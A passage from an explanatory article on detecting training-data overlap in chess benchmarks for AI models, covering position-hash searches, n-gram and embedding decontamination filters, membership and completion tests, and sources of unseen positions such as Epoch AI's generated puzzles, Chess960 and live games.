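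2. Add the keys of these variants to the hash table for the exact search. For 10,000 such items, that makes about 9 million hashes, or 72 megabytes.
3. Whenever a variant matches a training position, have an engine check whether the test item's solution still works there. If it does, flag the item as a near duplicate.

The engine only has to examine the matches, and this would separate the a-pawn variant from the h-pawn variant. The search misses positions that differ in two or more places, including most of the 1,296 back-rank mates.

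The tester can then divide the items into exact matches, near duplicates and the rest, balance the groups for difficulty, and score each group separately. If the model scores much lower on the rest than on the near duplicates, it probably depends on close matches. If the two scores are similar, close matches probably explain little of its performance, though it may still be using patterns it learned from more distant positions.

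## Checking for overlap when the training data cannot be inspected

All the searches described so far need the training data, which most developers of commercial models keep private. An outside tester has to work from what the developer has disclosed, public data that may resemble the training set, and the model's answers. GPT-4 is a good first case because OpenAI published a few facts about its chess data.

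### GPT-4 and the Lichess puzzles

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether a strong model can learn a task well from a weaker model's flawed answers. One of its tasks, detailed in an appendix, was solving Lichess puzzles. The researchers trained smaller models from the GPT-4 family on 50,000 puzzles, had them answer another 50,000, and trained larger models on those answers. They then tested the larger models on 5,000 further puzzles, scoring only the first move.

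GPT-4's pretraining data included games in PGN, but only those with players rated 1800 or higher. As Burns and colleagues point out, these games record the moves people played rather than the best ones, so they could have leaked a puzzle's source game but not its engine-checked solution.

Burns and colleagues followed the pretraining format and presented each puzzle as the list of moves that led up to it. If the source game was in the pretraining data, the model had already been trained to predict the next move from almost exactly the same text.

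The appendix describes no overlap check. OpenAI could have run one easily, because each prompt is a move prefix of its source game. The appendix also doesn't mention keeping puzzles from the same game together, although the team did keep related questions together in its language tasks.

Burns and colleagues also tested the models without any training on puzzles. They call this a strong baseline, especially because the models had already trained on chess games. Some large models that learned from much weaker ones did worse than the same models with no puzzle training. But general chess skill and memory of particular source games would both raise the baseline score, so the baseline does not show how much each contributed.

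The paper lists "pretraining leakage" among the limitations of its method, but uses the term more broadly than overlap with the test set. The pretraining data contains a lot of skilled human work, so it may be artificially easy to draw out a strong model's abilities. Removing the source games of the 5,000 test puzzles from the training data would not solve that problem.

Outsiders may be able to use the rating limit to test whether the model has memorized the source games. They could compare the model's scores on puzzles from games between players rated just above 1800 with its scores on puzzles from games between players rated just below. The two groups of puzzles should be about equally hard, so a sudden rise in the score at 1800 would suggest memorization. However, the appendix doesn't name the archive, and an 1800 rating can mean different strengths on different sites. Web pages in the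 training data may also have included games below the limit.

### How developers filter text

Developers who check for overlap mostly look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. *Infini-gram* (2024) removed a document from its reference data if at least 80% of the document's 13-grams also occurred in the test data. This removed 730,437 of the 931 million documents in the RedPajama collection, or 0.08%. A long web page that quotes a single test question would pass this filter, because most of its n-grams come from the rest of the page.

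The Allen Institute for AI uses a finer method, which it describes in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its tool, decon, works as follows:

1. Split each test item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage to read.
2. Look for n-grams from the questions in each training document.
3. After a match, extend the search in both directions, and stop following a test item after 11 misses.
4. Score the overlap, giving more weight to n-grams that occur in few test items.

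The score for the question is the total weight of the n-grams it shares with the document, divided by the total weight of all its n-grams. Suppose a question has four n-grams with weights 1, 1, 3 and 5. A document that lacks only one of the two common n-grams scores 9/10, while a document that lacks only the rarest scores 5/10. If an item has both a question and an answer, the question normally counts for 75% of the final score and the answer for 25%. Short items need a closer match than long ones.

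*K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open language models, used the same tool with 8-token n-grams to search for items from 208 benchmarks. It removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher, but only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results, none of which is a chess test. It warns that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter NVIDIA uses to try to catch benchmark overlap in its post-training data, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and solve problems. The filter compares each training sample with every benchmark question by shared runs of 8 and 13 words, and by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). Pairs that score high enough go to another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which judges whether training on the sample would give an unfair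 advantage.

NVIDIA tested the filter on altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations. Searching for shared runs of words alone found about a quarter of them. Embeddings alone found 61.2% for one benchmark and 47.4% for the other, and the judge found 87.5% and 79.1%. The judge wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. On the real training data, the filter removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total. These samples matched 6% of the benchmark questions.

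Still, the judge sees only pairs flagged by one of the first two comparisons, so the filter misses any contaminated sample that scores low on both. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a similar combination of n-grams, embeddings and a model as judge, followed by human inspection. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which describes a smaller model, states that its n-gram filter "is not a proof of zero contamination".

An outsider may have to search for these details. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of the models and data behind recent language models, found records of decontamination scattered across model cards, dataset cards and figure captions. The tester should look for the list of benchmarks as well as the method, because a developer can say it decontaminated its data without having filtered for a particular chess test.

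### Why text filters miss chess positions

These three lines all describe the position after White's third move in a common opening, the Ruy Lopez:

`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5`

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5`

`r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3`

The first is PGN, the second is UCI and the third is FEN. If a filter splits them at the spaces, they have no words in common. If it also drops punctuation, the PGN and the FEN share only the number 3.

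The FEN is also too short for some filters. It has six parts separated by spaces, so it contains no 8-word run. Splitting it at the slashes as well gives 13 parts and therefore one 13-word run, which matches only if both move counters match.

A filter can fail to match two PGN records of the same game. The prompts in OpenAI's puzzle test repeat the move number before each of Black's moves, as in `1. d4 1... Nf6 2. Nf3 2... d5`, while ordinary PGN has `1. d4 Nf6 2. Nf3 d5`. Because of the extra numbers, the two versions never share more than three words in a row, so a search for 5-word runs would find no overlap even between complete records of the game.

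N-grams can also produce false matches. Two games that follow the same opening for ten moves share a run of 30 words, counting the move numbers, but a test position from move 25 may occur in only one of them.

Embeddings are unlikely to solve the problem. An embedding may show that a PGN record and a FEN are both about chess, but it can't show that they contain the same position unless it reflects the result of replaying the moves. A language model acting as judge might replay them, but in a filter like NVIDIA's, it would receive only pairs that n-grams or embeddings had already flagged. NVIDIA's published test of the filter used questions about computer tasks and science, so it doesn't measure how well the filter works on game records.

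Comparing position keys is still the reliable method, but it requires access to the corpus. An outsider's most useful request is therefore that the developer run this comparison and publish the number of matches.

### Overlap that remains after filtering

A filter can leave a lot of overlap even in ordinary text. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) examined the training data of their own model, which detects harmful requests and replies in Russian and English. They had filtered candidate training examples against four test sets, including the English set Aegis-2.0. When they searched the data again after training, 21.3% of the Aegis-2.0 test prompts still overlapped with it, including 176 word-for-word copies with real content.

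The main reason was probably that the removal rule differed between stages. Some stages dropped any example with more than 50% overlap. The stage that supplied most of the data dropped only exact copies of whole messages of at least 40 characters, and flagged near matches without removing them. A stricter rule had removed too many harmless examples that the team had deliberately paired with harmful ones on the same topic.

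The team had not included a Russian test of prompt injection (attempts to override a model's instructions) in the filter, and its overlap with the training data was 27.1%. An English translation of the same 4,417 items had an overlap of only 0.07%. The search compared words within one language, so it could not match an English item to its Russian original in the training data. Oblakov and colleagues rightly do not take the low figure as evidence that the English test is clean.

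They also rescored the model without the overlapping items. Removing 199 exact matches from Aegis-2.0 changed its F1 score, which combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms, from 0.8229 to 0.8230. A much stricter cut lowered it to 0.809. On the Russian test, the model missed only 4 of the 4,417 attacks, so removing items could hardly change the result. It detected at least 99.8% of the attacks that the search did not match, according to the formula for unseen items in an earlier section. But that calculation counts every overlap the search missed as unseen, including any reworded copies.

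Oblakov and colleagues tested the search by putting known test items, some of them shortened, back into the data and confirming that the search found them. The check with known source games described earlier does the same for chess, and it should cover several notations.

### What an outsider can check

Without the developer's help, a tester has five main checks.

| Check | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
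|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | The game is old enough to have been in the data | The same position may occur in earlier games |
| Public databases | The developer could have obtained the game | The database may lack games that the developer had |
| Open training corpora | The item has reached at least one training set | The closed model may have trained on other data |
| Completion test | The model reproduces text that it could hardly have guessed | The model may have seen the text without memorising it |
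| Membership test | The model finds the text more predictable than comparable new text | The effect of training on it may be too small to measure |

The first three can show only that exposure was possible or likely. The last two look for traces of it in the model itself.

### Training cutoffs

A training cutoff rules out overlap with later games only if it covers every stage of training, and the date a developer gives may apply only to pretraining.

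The web pages in Olmo 3's pretraining data come from crawls between mid-2013 and late 2024. The model then went through further pretraining stages and several kinds of post-training before its release about a year after the last crawl. A puzzle collection could have entered the training data at any of these stages.

Models can also learn from other models. NVIDIA started its Nemotron 3.5 models from earlier ones and trained them to imitate the predictions of larger models. It later used newer data for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and receives a reward for success. If one of the larger models had trained on a set of puzzles, the smaller model could have gained some of the benefit even if its own data did not include them.

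The tester therefore needs the latest data cutoff across all training stages and teacher models. If the developer gives only a pretraining cutoff, the release date of the exact model version is a safer choice, provided the developer has not updated the model since.

If a model has no stated cutoff, the monthly Lichess files may help estimate one. The tester could run the same completion or membership test on games from each month and look for a sudden drop in scores. A drop would suggest when the model's Lichess training data ended, but its web text and puzzles could be more recent. If there is no drop, the model may have trained on no Lichess games, or trained on them without any measurable effect.

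A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on it. The audit of model dependencies found a configuration for NVIDIA's Nemotron models that used questions from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, to monitor training. NVIDIA also reported results on LiveCodeBench-style tests. Choosing between versions of a model by their scores on a test can inflate the final score, and neither a cutoff nor a search of the training data would reveal the inflation.

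### Public databases and open corpora

If a game is in a public database, a developer could have obtained it. Pleiss and colleagues used a database of masters' games to choose positions that models were likely to know. This check does little to distinguish between puzzles in a test made from Lichess puzzles, because they are all in the same public file. The number of copies of each puzzle across the web is more informative.

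A game that is available online may still be missing from a model's training data. The Allen Institute started with 252.6 billion web documents for Olmo 3, kept 38.7 billion after applying its filtering rules, and had 9.7 billion left after removing duplicates. The rules excluded documents with too few letters and digits, lines with too many numbers, and text that a classifier didn't recognise as English. A page containing only moves or FENs could easily fail one of these rules, while an article that quotes a game would have a better chance of passing. But a developer who wants chess games can add them separately, as OpenAI did.

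Some developers release their training data, which lets anyone search it. The K2-Horizon release includes 21.6 terabytes, and Infini-gram can look up runs of words in collections of about a trillion tokens. *INFUSER* (2026), which presents a method for improving a model's reasoning, compared its own documents with the 2,152,112 samples in a public Olmo 3 post-training set and found no near duplicates at the thresholds it used. This result is directly useful because the model it started from had trained on those samples.

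A tester can search an open corpus for a puzzle by looking for moves from the middle of the puzzle's source game, such as plies 25 to 35, in each of the notations above. If the tester can download the whole corpus, replaying its games is better.

For a closed model, finding a test item in someone else's corpus is only indirect evidence that the model was trained on it. The match shows that the item passed at least one developer's filters, which makes it more plausible that it passed another's. Finding no match provides very little evidence about a model trained on different data.

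### Completion tests

In a completion test, the tester gives a model the beginning of a text and checks whether it reproduces the rest. For chess, the text is a game's move list, and the test is most useful when the remaining moves are ones a good player would not expect. A model that finds the rook check in puzzle 00sJ9 may have calculated it, but if it also reproduces a string of odd pawn moves by an unknown player, it has probably memorised the game.

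A long run of correct moves is stronger evidence than a single one, but a skilled model can produce one too. The better of Dziwniel and Lu's two models predicted 56.19% of human moves. If each prediction were independent, a model with that accuracy would get ten moves in a row right in about three of every 1,000 games, and 20 in a row in about one of every 100,000. Real runs would probably be more common, because forced recaptures and familiar openings make some sequences easy to predict.

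The tester should therefore begin well after the opening and give the model a control group of games that cannot be in its training data, such as games played after its release with similar ratings, openings and time limits. If the model completes many more of the older games, it has probably memorised some of them.

The Lichess puzzle file also allows a test that a model cannot pass through chess skill. The tester can give the model the FEN from puzzle 00sJ9 and ask for the identifier of the source game, `gyFeQsOE`. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ possible strings of eight letters and digits, so a correct answer is very unlikely to be a guess. Giving the puzzle's difficulty rating, 2671, would be weaker evidence because the rating is easier to guess. The tester has to turn off web search and other tools first, or the model may look up the answer.

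Failing this test is only weak evidence that a model has not learned the solution. A developer may have deleted the identifiers before training, and a model is unlikely to memorise a random string that it has seen only once or twice.

### Membership tests and a method that failed

A membership test estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data. One common method uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. Another, Min-k% Prob, uses only the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities, for example the bottom 20%. Training on a text tends to make even its surprising parts more predictable. Both methods need the model's probability for each token, which a commercial service may not provide.

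CDD, short for Contamination Detection via output Distribution, needs only the model's answers. The tester asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it answers, and measures how similar the answers are, because a model that has memorised an answer should keep repeating it.

*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) tested these methods on language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The training data contained known test questions once, five or ten times. The table shows results for the largest model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

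| Share of the model trained | Copies of each question | CDD | Perplexity | Min-k% Prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.2% | 1 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| About 0.2% | 10 | 51% | 78% | 77% |
| About 6% | 1 | 50% | 75% | 74% |
| About 6% | 10 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

With a single copy of each leaked question in the training data, CDD did no better than guessing, even when perplexity and Min-k% Prob identified every question correctly. Across 27 combinations of dataset, training method and number of copies, CDD was more than 55% accurate in only seven, compared with 26 for perplexity and 25 for Min-k% Prob. CDD worked only when the model had memorised answers so well that it kept repeating nearly the same text. A model could learn from the leaked questions without memorising them that well.

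The good results for the other two methods probably overstate what an outsider could achieve. Sela set the thresholds on the same questions used to measure accuracy. The seen and unseen questions were also drawn at random from one dataset, so they differed little apart from exposure. Training went through the data three times shortly before the test, so even a single copy meant three exposures. A game in a commercial model's pretraining data may have appeared once among trillions of tokens. But earlier work cited by Sela found that larger models memorise more, so results for such small models, good or bad, may not carry over to larger ones.

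CDD is also a poor fit for chess puzzles, because the answer is usually a single move and a strong player will give the same correct move every time. A model that solves a puzzle by calculation would therefore look contaminated. The method makes more sense for long continuations of a game, where many moves are reasonable.

Perplexity and Min-k% Prob are better suited to move lists, but they too need a control group, because a game the model was never trained on may still be predictable if the players followed a common opening and made sensible moves. Suppose a test flags 580 of 1,000 suspect games and 420 of 1,000 comparable new games. The 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is good evidence that the model was trained on some of the suspect games. But the test would have flagged about 420 of the suspect games even if the model had been trained on none of them,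 so the tester cannot use the flags to decide which games to remove.

Contamination from reinforcement learning may be harder to detect. The reward depends on the model's answer, so training need not make the question's text more predictable, and perplexity on the question could stay almost the same. If training also makes the model answer more consistently on new questions, CDD will have a smaller difference to detect. Sela's accuracy figures don't apply here because the experiments used only ordinary training on questions and answers. The risk is real, since NVIDIA's filter removed 5,878 samples meant for reinforcement learning. Lichess puzzles suit this kind of training because a program can check the answers.

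### How much a negative result is worth

A well-controlled completion or membership test can show that a model was exposed to a test item, or to some items in a set, but it cannot rule out exposure, because a model can learn from an item without leaving a trace that the test detects.

A negative result is stronger evidence that a model did not train on the test set when the check detects such training more often. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model trained on the test set, and the check never raises a false alarm. If the check detects 10% of such cases, a negative result lowers the chance only to 47%. If it detects 90%, the chance falls to 9%.

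For a closed model, the tester rarely knows how often a membership test detects contamination. Some membership tests, including one that Sela cites, come with a formal guarantee about false positives. Such a guarantee limits how often the test flags a clean model, but not how often it misses a contaminated one.

Famous games can serve as a rough check on a completion test, because a large language model's training data almost certainly includes the most widely reprinted ones. If the test fails to detect even those, a negative result for an anonymous blitz game is not evidence that the game was absent from the training data. If it does detect them, the test can work on this model, but a blitz game that appears only once in the training data would be much harder to detect.

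## Where to get test positions that are less likely to have been seen

A tester who cannot inspect a model's training data can still choose positions that are unlikely to be in it. These can come from new games, engines, random moves or games with changed rules. But positions from outside the public archive often look less like those people reach in play, so the choice of source also changes what the test measures.

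### New and unpublished games by people

Games played after the training cutoff are the most realistic source of unseen positions. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) uses Lichess games from September 2026 to compare three models that predict human moves: Marcus' own Chessbook-1 (training data ending in July 2026), Maia-3 (July 2025) and Allie 2.0 (August 2026). None of them could have trained on the test games. One test set has 30,000 positions from rated games at every speed, and the other has 28,000 from blitz games, 4,000 in each of seven rating bands.

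New games still repeat old opening positions, as they did in Walker and Lyons' test. That may be acceptable in a test of human move prediction. For a test of calculation, the builder can skip the opening and check the remaining positions against the older files. The test then no longer measures how well a model handles openings, but it loses little else.

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng and colleagues put the supply of new Lichess puzzles at about one million a year, or 2,700 a day. Even if only one in ten came from a recent game, a tester could collect 1,000 such puzzles in four days. The main uncertainty is whether the developer's stated cutoff covers every stage of training.

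The cutoff matters less for unpublished games. A chess club may have scoresheets that nobody has typed in, or a tester could pay players for new games and ask them to keep the records private. Handwritten moves need careful checking, since one misread square can change every later position. A few hundred games from one club cover a narrow range of players, so a score on them is a weaker guide to performance against people in general.

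Positions from unpublished club games may still be public. A player who goes over a club game on Lichess may add some of its positions, with engine scores, to the public evaluation file without publishing the game.

### Games between engines

An engine can produce new games without human players, and a stronger setting of the same engine can supply the answers. But engine games repeat one another. To train one version of KinGPT, Tang had full-strength Stockfish 18 play 50 games against each of 21 weakened versions of itself, half with each colour. The 1,050 games produced 54,681 different positions, with an overlap of about 9% between games. Tang attributes the overlap to the lack of an opening book, a list of prepared first moves that makes programs start their games differently.

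If 9% of the recorded positions were repeats, each game contributed about five of them. An engine with fixed settings tends to choose the same move in the same position, so two games may not diverge until the weaker side varies its play. Anyone who splits engine games into training and test sets therefore has to check for overlap, just as with human games.

Starting games from an opening book makes them differ from one another, but the book's positions are well known. Mészáros and colleagues started the standard games in their engine tournament from the *Encyclopaedia of Chess Openings*, which suits a tournament because the games only have to differ. For a test set of unseen positions, it is better to start from random moves.

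The games also have to be newly generated, because developers can train on published engine games as easily as on human ones. Tang notes that ChessGPT's training corpus contained both.

Engine games are no use for testing the prediction of human moves. They are also a poor source of typical human mistakes, because the mistakes a weakened engine makes may not be ones that a person would make.

### Random moves and random boards

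Random legal moves quickly lead to positions that are not in the archive, as they did in Walker and Lyons' random games. These positions are very easy to generate, but they are poor for testing strategy. After 20 random plies, pieces often stand undefended, and the best move may be to take one. Improving the pawn structure matters little when either side can win a rook immediately. A test built from these positions mostly measures whether a model can read the board, follow the rules and calculate a few moves ahead.

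Placing the pieces at random produces even less familiar boards. Pleiss and colleagues found that language models made far more illegal moves on such boards. The builder has to discard impossible positions, such as those in which the side that has just moved is in check. Many of the remaining positions are so one-sided that a dozen different moves would win, so accepting only the engine's first choice would mark good answers wrong. Even after filtering, the score is a poor guide to how a model plays normal chess.

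Starting with random moves and continuing with engine play keeps most of the novelty and gives more natural positions.

### Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a good example of this mixed method. It has 100 positions in which a model must find the best move. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, generated them as follows:

1. A program plays the first six full moves (12 plies) at random.
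2. Stockfish plays the rest of the game at a randomly chosen strength.
3. Full-strength Stockfish goes through the finished game and looks for positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed.
4. The program removes positions in which the best move captures an undefended piece, or captures a more valuable piece with a less valuable one.

The process yielded about one position for every five games, so the whole test would have needed roughly 500 games. The fourth step deals with the main weakness of random play, which is that in many positions the best move is an obvious capture.

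The puzzle selection also excludes positions with several equally good plans, so the test doesn't measure how a model chooses between sound moves, which is a large part of strategy.

A model receives the position as a FEN, can use up to one million output tokens, and submits its move as a start square and an end square, such as `b1c3`. This format cannot show which piece a pawn becomes on promotion, so a builder who copies the method should allow a fifth character.

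To provide a human baseline, five players each tried 20 randomly chosen puzzles without help:

| Player | Rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2.0 minutes |
| B | 2035 | 15 of 20 (75%) | Not reported |
| C | 2265 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3.2 minutes |
| D | 1700 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 6.5 minutes |
| E | 2000 (Chess.com) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6.8 minutes |

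Player D has only 19 puzzles because Epoch AI accidentally showed this player the engine's solution to one. A score of 75% on 20 puzzles has a margin of error of about ±19 points, so it isn't surprising that player B did better than the higher-rated player C. AI models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the sampled puzzles than on the full set. If people find the same puzzles hard, these players would have done slightly better on the full set.

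When Epoch AI published the test on 10 December 2025, the best score by a frontier model was below 40%. That score is a poor guide to current models, because it is a year old and comes from the first version of the test.

#### The audit and version 2

Generality Labs, an independent organisation that audits benchmarks, reviewed the test in October 2026 and gave it a "Verified" verdict. It also found that the language model used to extract moves from the answers occasionally made errors, and that several configurations of Claude often ran out of tokens before answering. Epoch AI had not publicly documented the differences between versions, and token budgets varied even within one version.

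Epoch AI released version 2 on 14 October 2026 and re-ran every model it could. A program now compares the submitted move directly with the answer key. If a model reaches its output limit, the program prompts it to continue. If the model has used its whole budget, the program prompts it for an immediate answer. Content filters still blocked 25 of 14,800 answers in version 2.0.0. Epoch AI also published the code and a changelog. The new scores are broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable, so Epoch AI no longer shows the old ones.

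These repairs matter for anyone who uses new positions to look for memorisation. If a model reasons for longer about unfamiliar positions, it will run out of tokens more often, and a tester could mistake the missing answers for a failure to generalise.

Epoch AI could not establish which version of Stockfish it had used to create the puzzles. A different version might choose another move or rate a second move as equally good. Reanalysing 100 positions with a current version would take little time and reveal any disputed answers, but nobody can be sure of reproducing the original run without the version number.

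#### Are the positions really new?

Epoch AI states that the positions "do not appear in any other source". Its description of the method mentions no search of the archives, so the claim appears to rest on how it made the positions, which is still a good reason to believe it. With about 20 legal moves at each of the first 12 plies, there are 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵, possible sequences. That is more than 500,000 times the number of standard games on Lichess, so even if every game had a different opening, a random opening would have about one chance in 500,000 of matching one of them.

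Positions are easier to match than move sequences, because many move orders can lead to the same board. But each puzzle arises after further moves by the engine, so a game in the archive would have to reach that later position too. Matches are most likely in endgames, where unrelated games can reach the same position because few pieces are left. Any of the 100 puzzles with only six or seven pieces is worth checking separately.

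The positions are no longer private. Epoch AI shows two of them on the test's web page and has published logs of models' answers to version 1, whose prompts contain the FENs. Its account of version 2 doesn't mention new positions, so the old logs probably contain the current puzzles. A model with training data from after December 2025 may therefore have been trained on these puzzles, and perhaps on other models' attempts to solve them.

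### Searching the archive anyway

The estimate above assumes that the generator worked as intended. The hash-table search described earlier can test that assumption, with a few additions for a generated set:

1. Remove duplicates from the generated set, and keep only one position per game.
2. Add a few hundred positions that are known to be in the archive.
3. Search the puzzle file and the evaluation file as well as the game files. A generated position may match an engine evaluation even if no published game contains it.
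4. Look at the ply at which each match occurs.

The known positions matter more here than in a search for source games, because a builder expects no matches for a generated set and a faulty key would also produce none. The ply of each match is useful because several middlegame matches would suggest a fault in the generator, such as a setting that skipped the random moves.

If the search finds none of 100 generated positions in the archive, up to about 3% of the generator's output could still overlap with it, at 95% confidence, so a second batch from the same generator needs its own search.

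Epoch AI's generator is public, so a developer could use it to make a million training puzzles without repeating any of the 100 in the test. An archive search would not detect training on those puzzles.

### Puzzles from a generative model

A neural network can create positions without playing a game. Feng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained several kinds of network on 4.4 million Lichess puzzles and had each generate a million positions. Their transformer, which writes a FEN one symbol at a time, produced boards that were 99% legal, but only 0.22% of them passed both tests for a good puzzle. One move must be much better than any other, and the solution must be counter-intuitive, which mostly means that Stockfish has to search deeply to find it.

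Feng and colleagues then trained the transformer further with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a position that passed both tests, 0 for a legal position that failed either test, and −2 for an illegal position. With this reward alone, the network soon generated the same successful puzzle repeatedly.

They therefore added a novelty condition. They rewarded a puzzle only if its board and solution were both far enough, by edit distance, from other successful puzzles in the same batch and from a sample of earlier ones. They also gave no reward for boards that the network could predict too easily. After this training, 2.5% of the network's positions passed both tests, compared with 2.1% of Lichess puzzles.

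This condition mainly rewards variety within the network's own output. A puzzle could meet it and still be a copy of one of the 4.4 million training puzzles. Another part of the reward discouraged the network from moving too far from what it had learned from Lichess, to keep the positions realistic.

Feng and colleagues measured novelty against the training data by calculating each position's distance from the nearest Lichess puzzle. They regard board distances of around 10 edits as relatively high novelty. Before reinforcement learning, the average distance was 9.0 edits for the transformer and 11.4 for the best of the other networks. Lichess puzzles were 11.9 edits apart by the same kind of measure.

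However, an average can hide copies, since it would fall by only about 0.1 if 1% of the transformer's positions were identical to training puzzles. The comparison also omits the archive's billions of games, where the same position may have occurred without becoming a puzzle. Someone building a test needs the number of exact matches in both the puzzle file and the game file.

Eight experienced players rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3. The network's puzzles, selected automatically, averaged 2.10 for creativity, compared with 1.70 for the Lichess puzzles. They scored lower on realism, at 2.28 compared with 2.53.

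Some of what the network learned to do would also harm a test. It added extra pieces, such as a second queen, until Feng and colleagues removed the reward for such boards. It also made positions artificially difficult for the engine, for example by giving the defender pointless checks. Such a puzzle may have a correct answer but test little that a player would recognise as skill.

A test made entirely of these puzzles leaves out quiet positions. It may also give the solver a hint, because if every solution is counter-intuitive, the obvious move is usually wrong.

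### Changed rules

Chess960 starts from one of 960 arrangements of the pieces behind the pawns, including the standard one, and both sides get the same arrangement. The goal is still checkmate, but memorised openings are of little use. Horde changes the game more, giving White 36 pawns and no king. Black wins by capturing all the pawns.

Mészáros and colleagues tested their ChessBench-trained model on both variants. In each game, it played 500 tournament games against five weakened engines, and it also played people and programs on Lichess:

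| Game | Legal moves | Place among six in the tournament | Lichess rating | Share of Lichess players below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 1550 | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 1571 | 42.9% |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 1178 | 8.4% |

In the tournament, the model's strength was between Stockfish levels 2 and 3 in standard chess, but between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960. On Lichess, its ratings in the two games were nearly the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games, whereas people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns. That is plausible, but they could not choose the model's opponents on Lichess, and the two ratings come from different groups of players. An engine is a better opponent for measuring how much a model depends on familiar positions, because the engine's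 strength should change less between the two games.

The unfamiliar opening moves themselves cannot explain the drop, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 tournament before the competitors took over.

Starting positions also make poor best-move questions. The model chose Stockfish's top move in only 22.7% of Chess960 starting positions, but one of the top ten moves in 88.8%. At most 20 moves are legal in these positions, and several are usually good.

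In Horde, the model won 31 of its 250 games as White. The paper reports 76 wins as Black, but its results table allows for only 45, and 76 is the total for both colours. The model's only input is a FEN, which didn't indicate that the goal had changed, so its low score reflects playing for the wrong goal as well as a lack of skill. A tester can explain the new rules to a language model in the prompt.

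Standard Stockfish cannot play Horde, so the answer key needs a different engine. Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports variants.

They knew what data their model was trained on, so they could be confident that the two variants were new to it. A commercial model may have trained on either variant, since people play both on Lichess. Chess960 has only 960 starting positions, so each has probably occurred in many games.

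Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) deals with this problem by keeping the game secret. The test has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. As in the chess test, a program played random games and kept positions with a single best move. Epoch AI withholds the prompt, the positions and the models' answers to make it harder for developers to prepare for the test. Developers have some reason to prepare, because Epoch AI includes both puzzle tests in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from 59 benchmarks. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key or searching for overlap.

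### Live games

A live game has no fixed list of questions that could leak, because the positions depend on both players' moves. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models in live games. At each turn, a model can retrieve the board, retrieve a list of legal moves, or make a move. It receives no record of earlier moves.

Each model first played 30 games as Black against a program that chose legal moves at random. On average, reasoning models won 45.4% of these games and other models won 0.7%. OpenAI's o3 won every game at medium reasoning effort. Some of the best models then played the Dragon 1 engine at various strengths, and o3 at low effort reached a rating of about 758, slightly above the average player on Chess.com.

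Newer models play much better. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard that uses engines as fixed reference points, rates GPT-6 Astra at 1996 after 61 games and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867 after 11. Its rating scale and playing conditions differ from those in LLM Chess, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 1,000 points.

Kolasani and colleagues argue that their changing games reduce memorisation. This is convincing for games against the random opponent, whose moves soon lead to positions that aren't in any archive. It is less convincing for games against Dragon, which could follow known openings for several moves. A model that has memorised an opening could then reach a good position without calculating, even if the earlier moves are withheld, because it can still recognise the position.

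In an earlier version of the paper, Kolasani and colleagues report that two models performed about the same when they also received the previous moves. But the opponent played at random, so the models had little chance of recognising a known game from its moves. The move history might help more against an engine. The leaderboard with the newer models supplies this history in ordinary chess notation, which most published games also use.

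A tester can avoid most previously seen positions by starting each game after a few random moves or from a Chess960 position. The tester should use an engine to check that each starting position is roughly balanced, and have each pair of opponents play it twice, swapping colours.

Live play makes it harder to separate chess skill from the ability to use the test's tools. Failures to follow instructions ended 71.9% of the games played by non-reasoning models. When Kolasani and colleagues removed the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score fell by almost 30 points and o4-mini's by 10. Giving o4-mini a FEN instead of the usual board raised its score by over 15 points.

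Precise results also take many model calls, because each game needs dozens and gives only one result. A score of 50% from 30 games has a margin of error of about ±18 points, and the leaderboard's range for Claude Fable 5.2 runs from 1637 to 2098. Scoring every move with an engine gives more information, but the test then compares models on different positions.

### The sources compared

A test of human move prediction must use games between people. For a test of calculation, random openings followed by engine play are a good default, because they are easy to produce and the tester can check that the positions are new by searching an archive. Some games from after the cutoff are worth adding to see whether the results also hold in ordinary positions. The table applies to fresh material that the tester has not yet published.

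| Source | Novelty | Realism | Cost | Answer key | What the test stops measuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games after the cutoff | High after the opening, if the cutoff is right | Very high | Low | The human move, or engine analysis | Opening play, if the tester removes familiar positions |
| Unpublished games | High after the opening, if the games stayed private | Very high | High | The human move, or engine analysis | Performance across a wide range of players |
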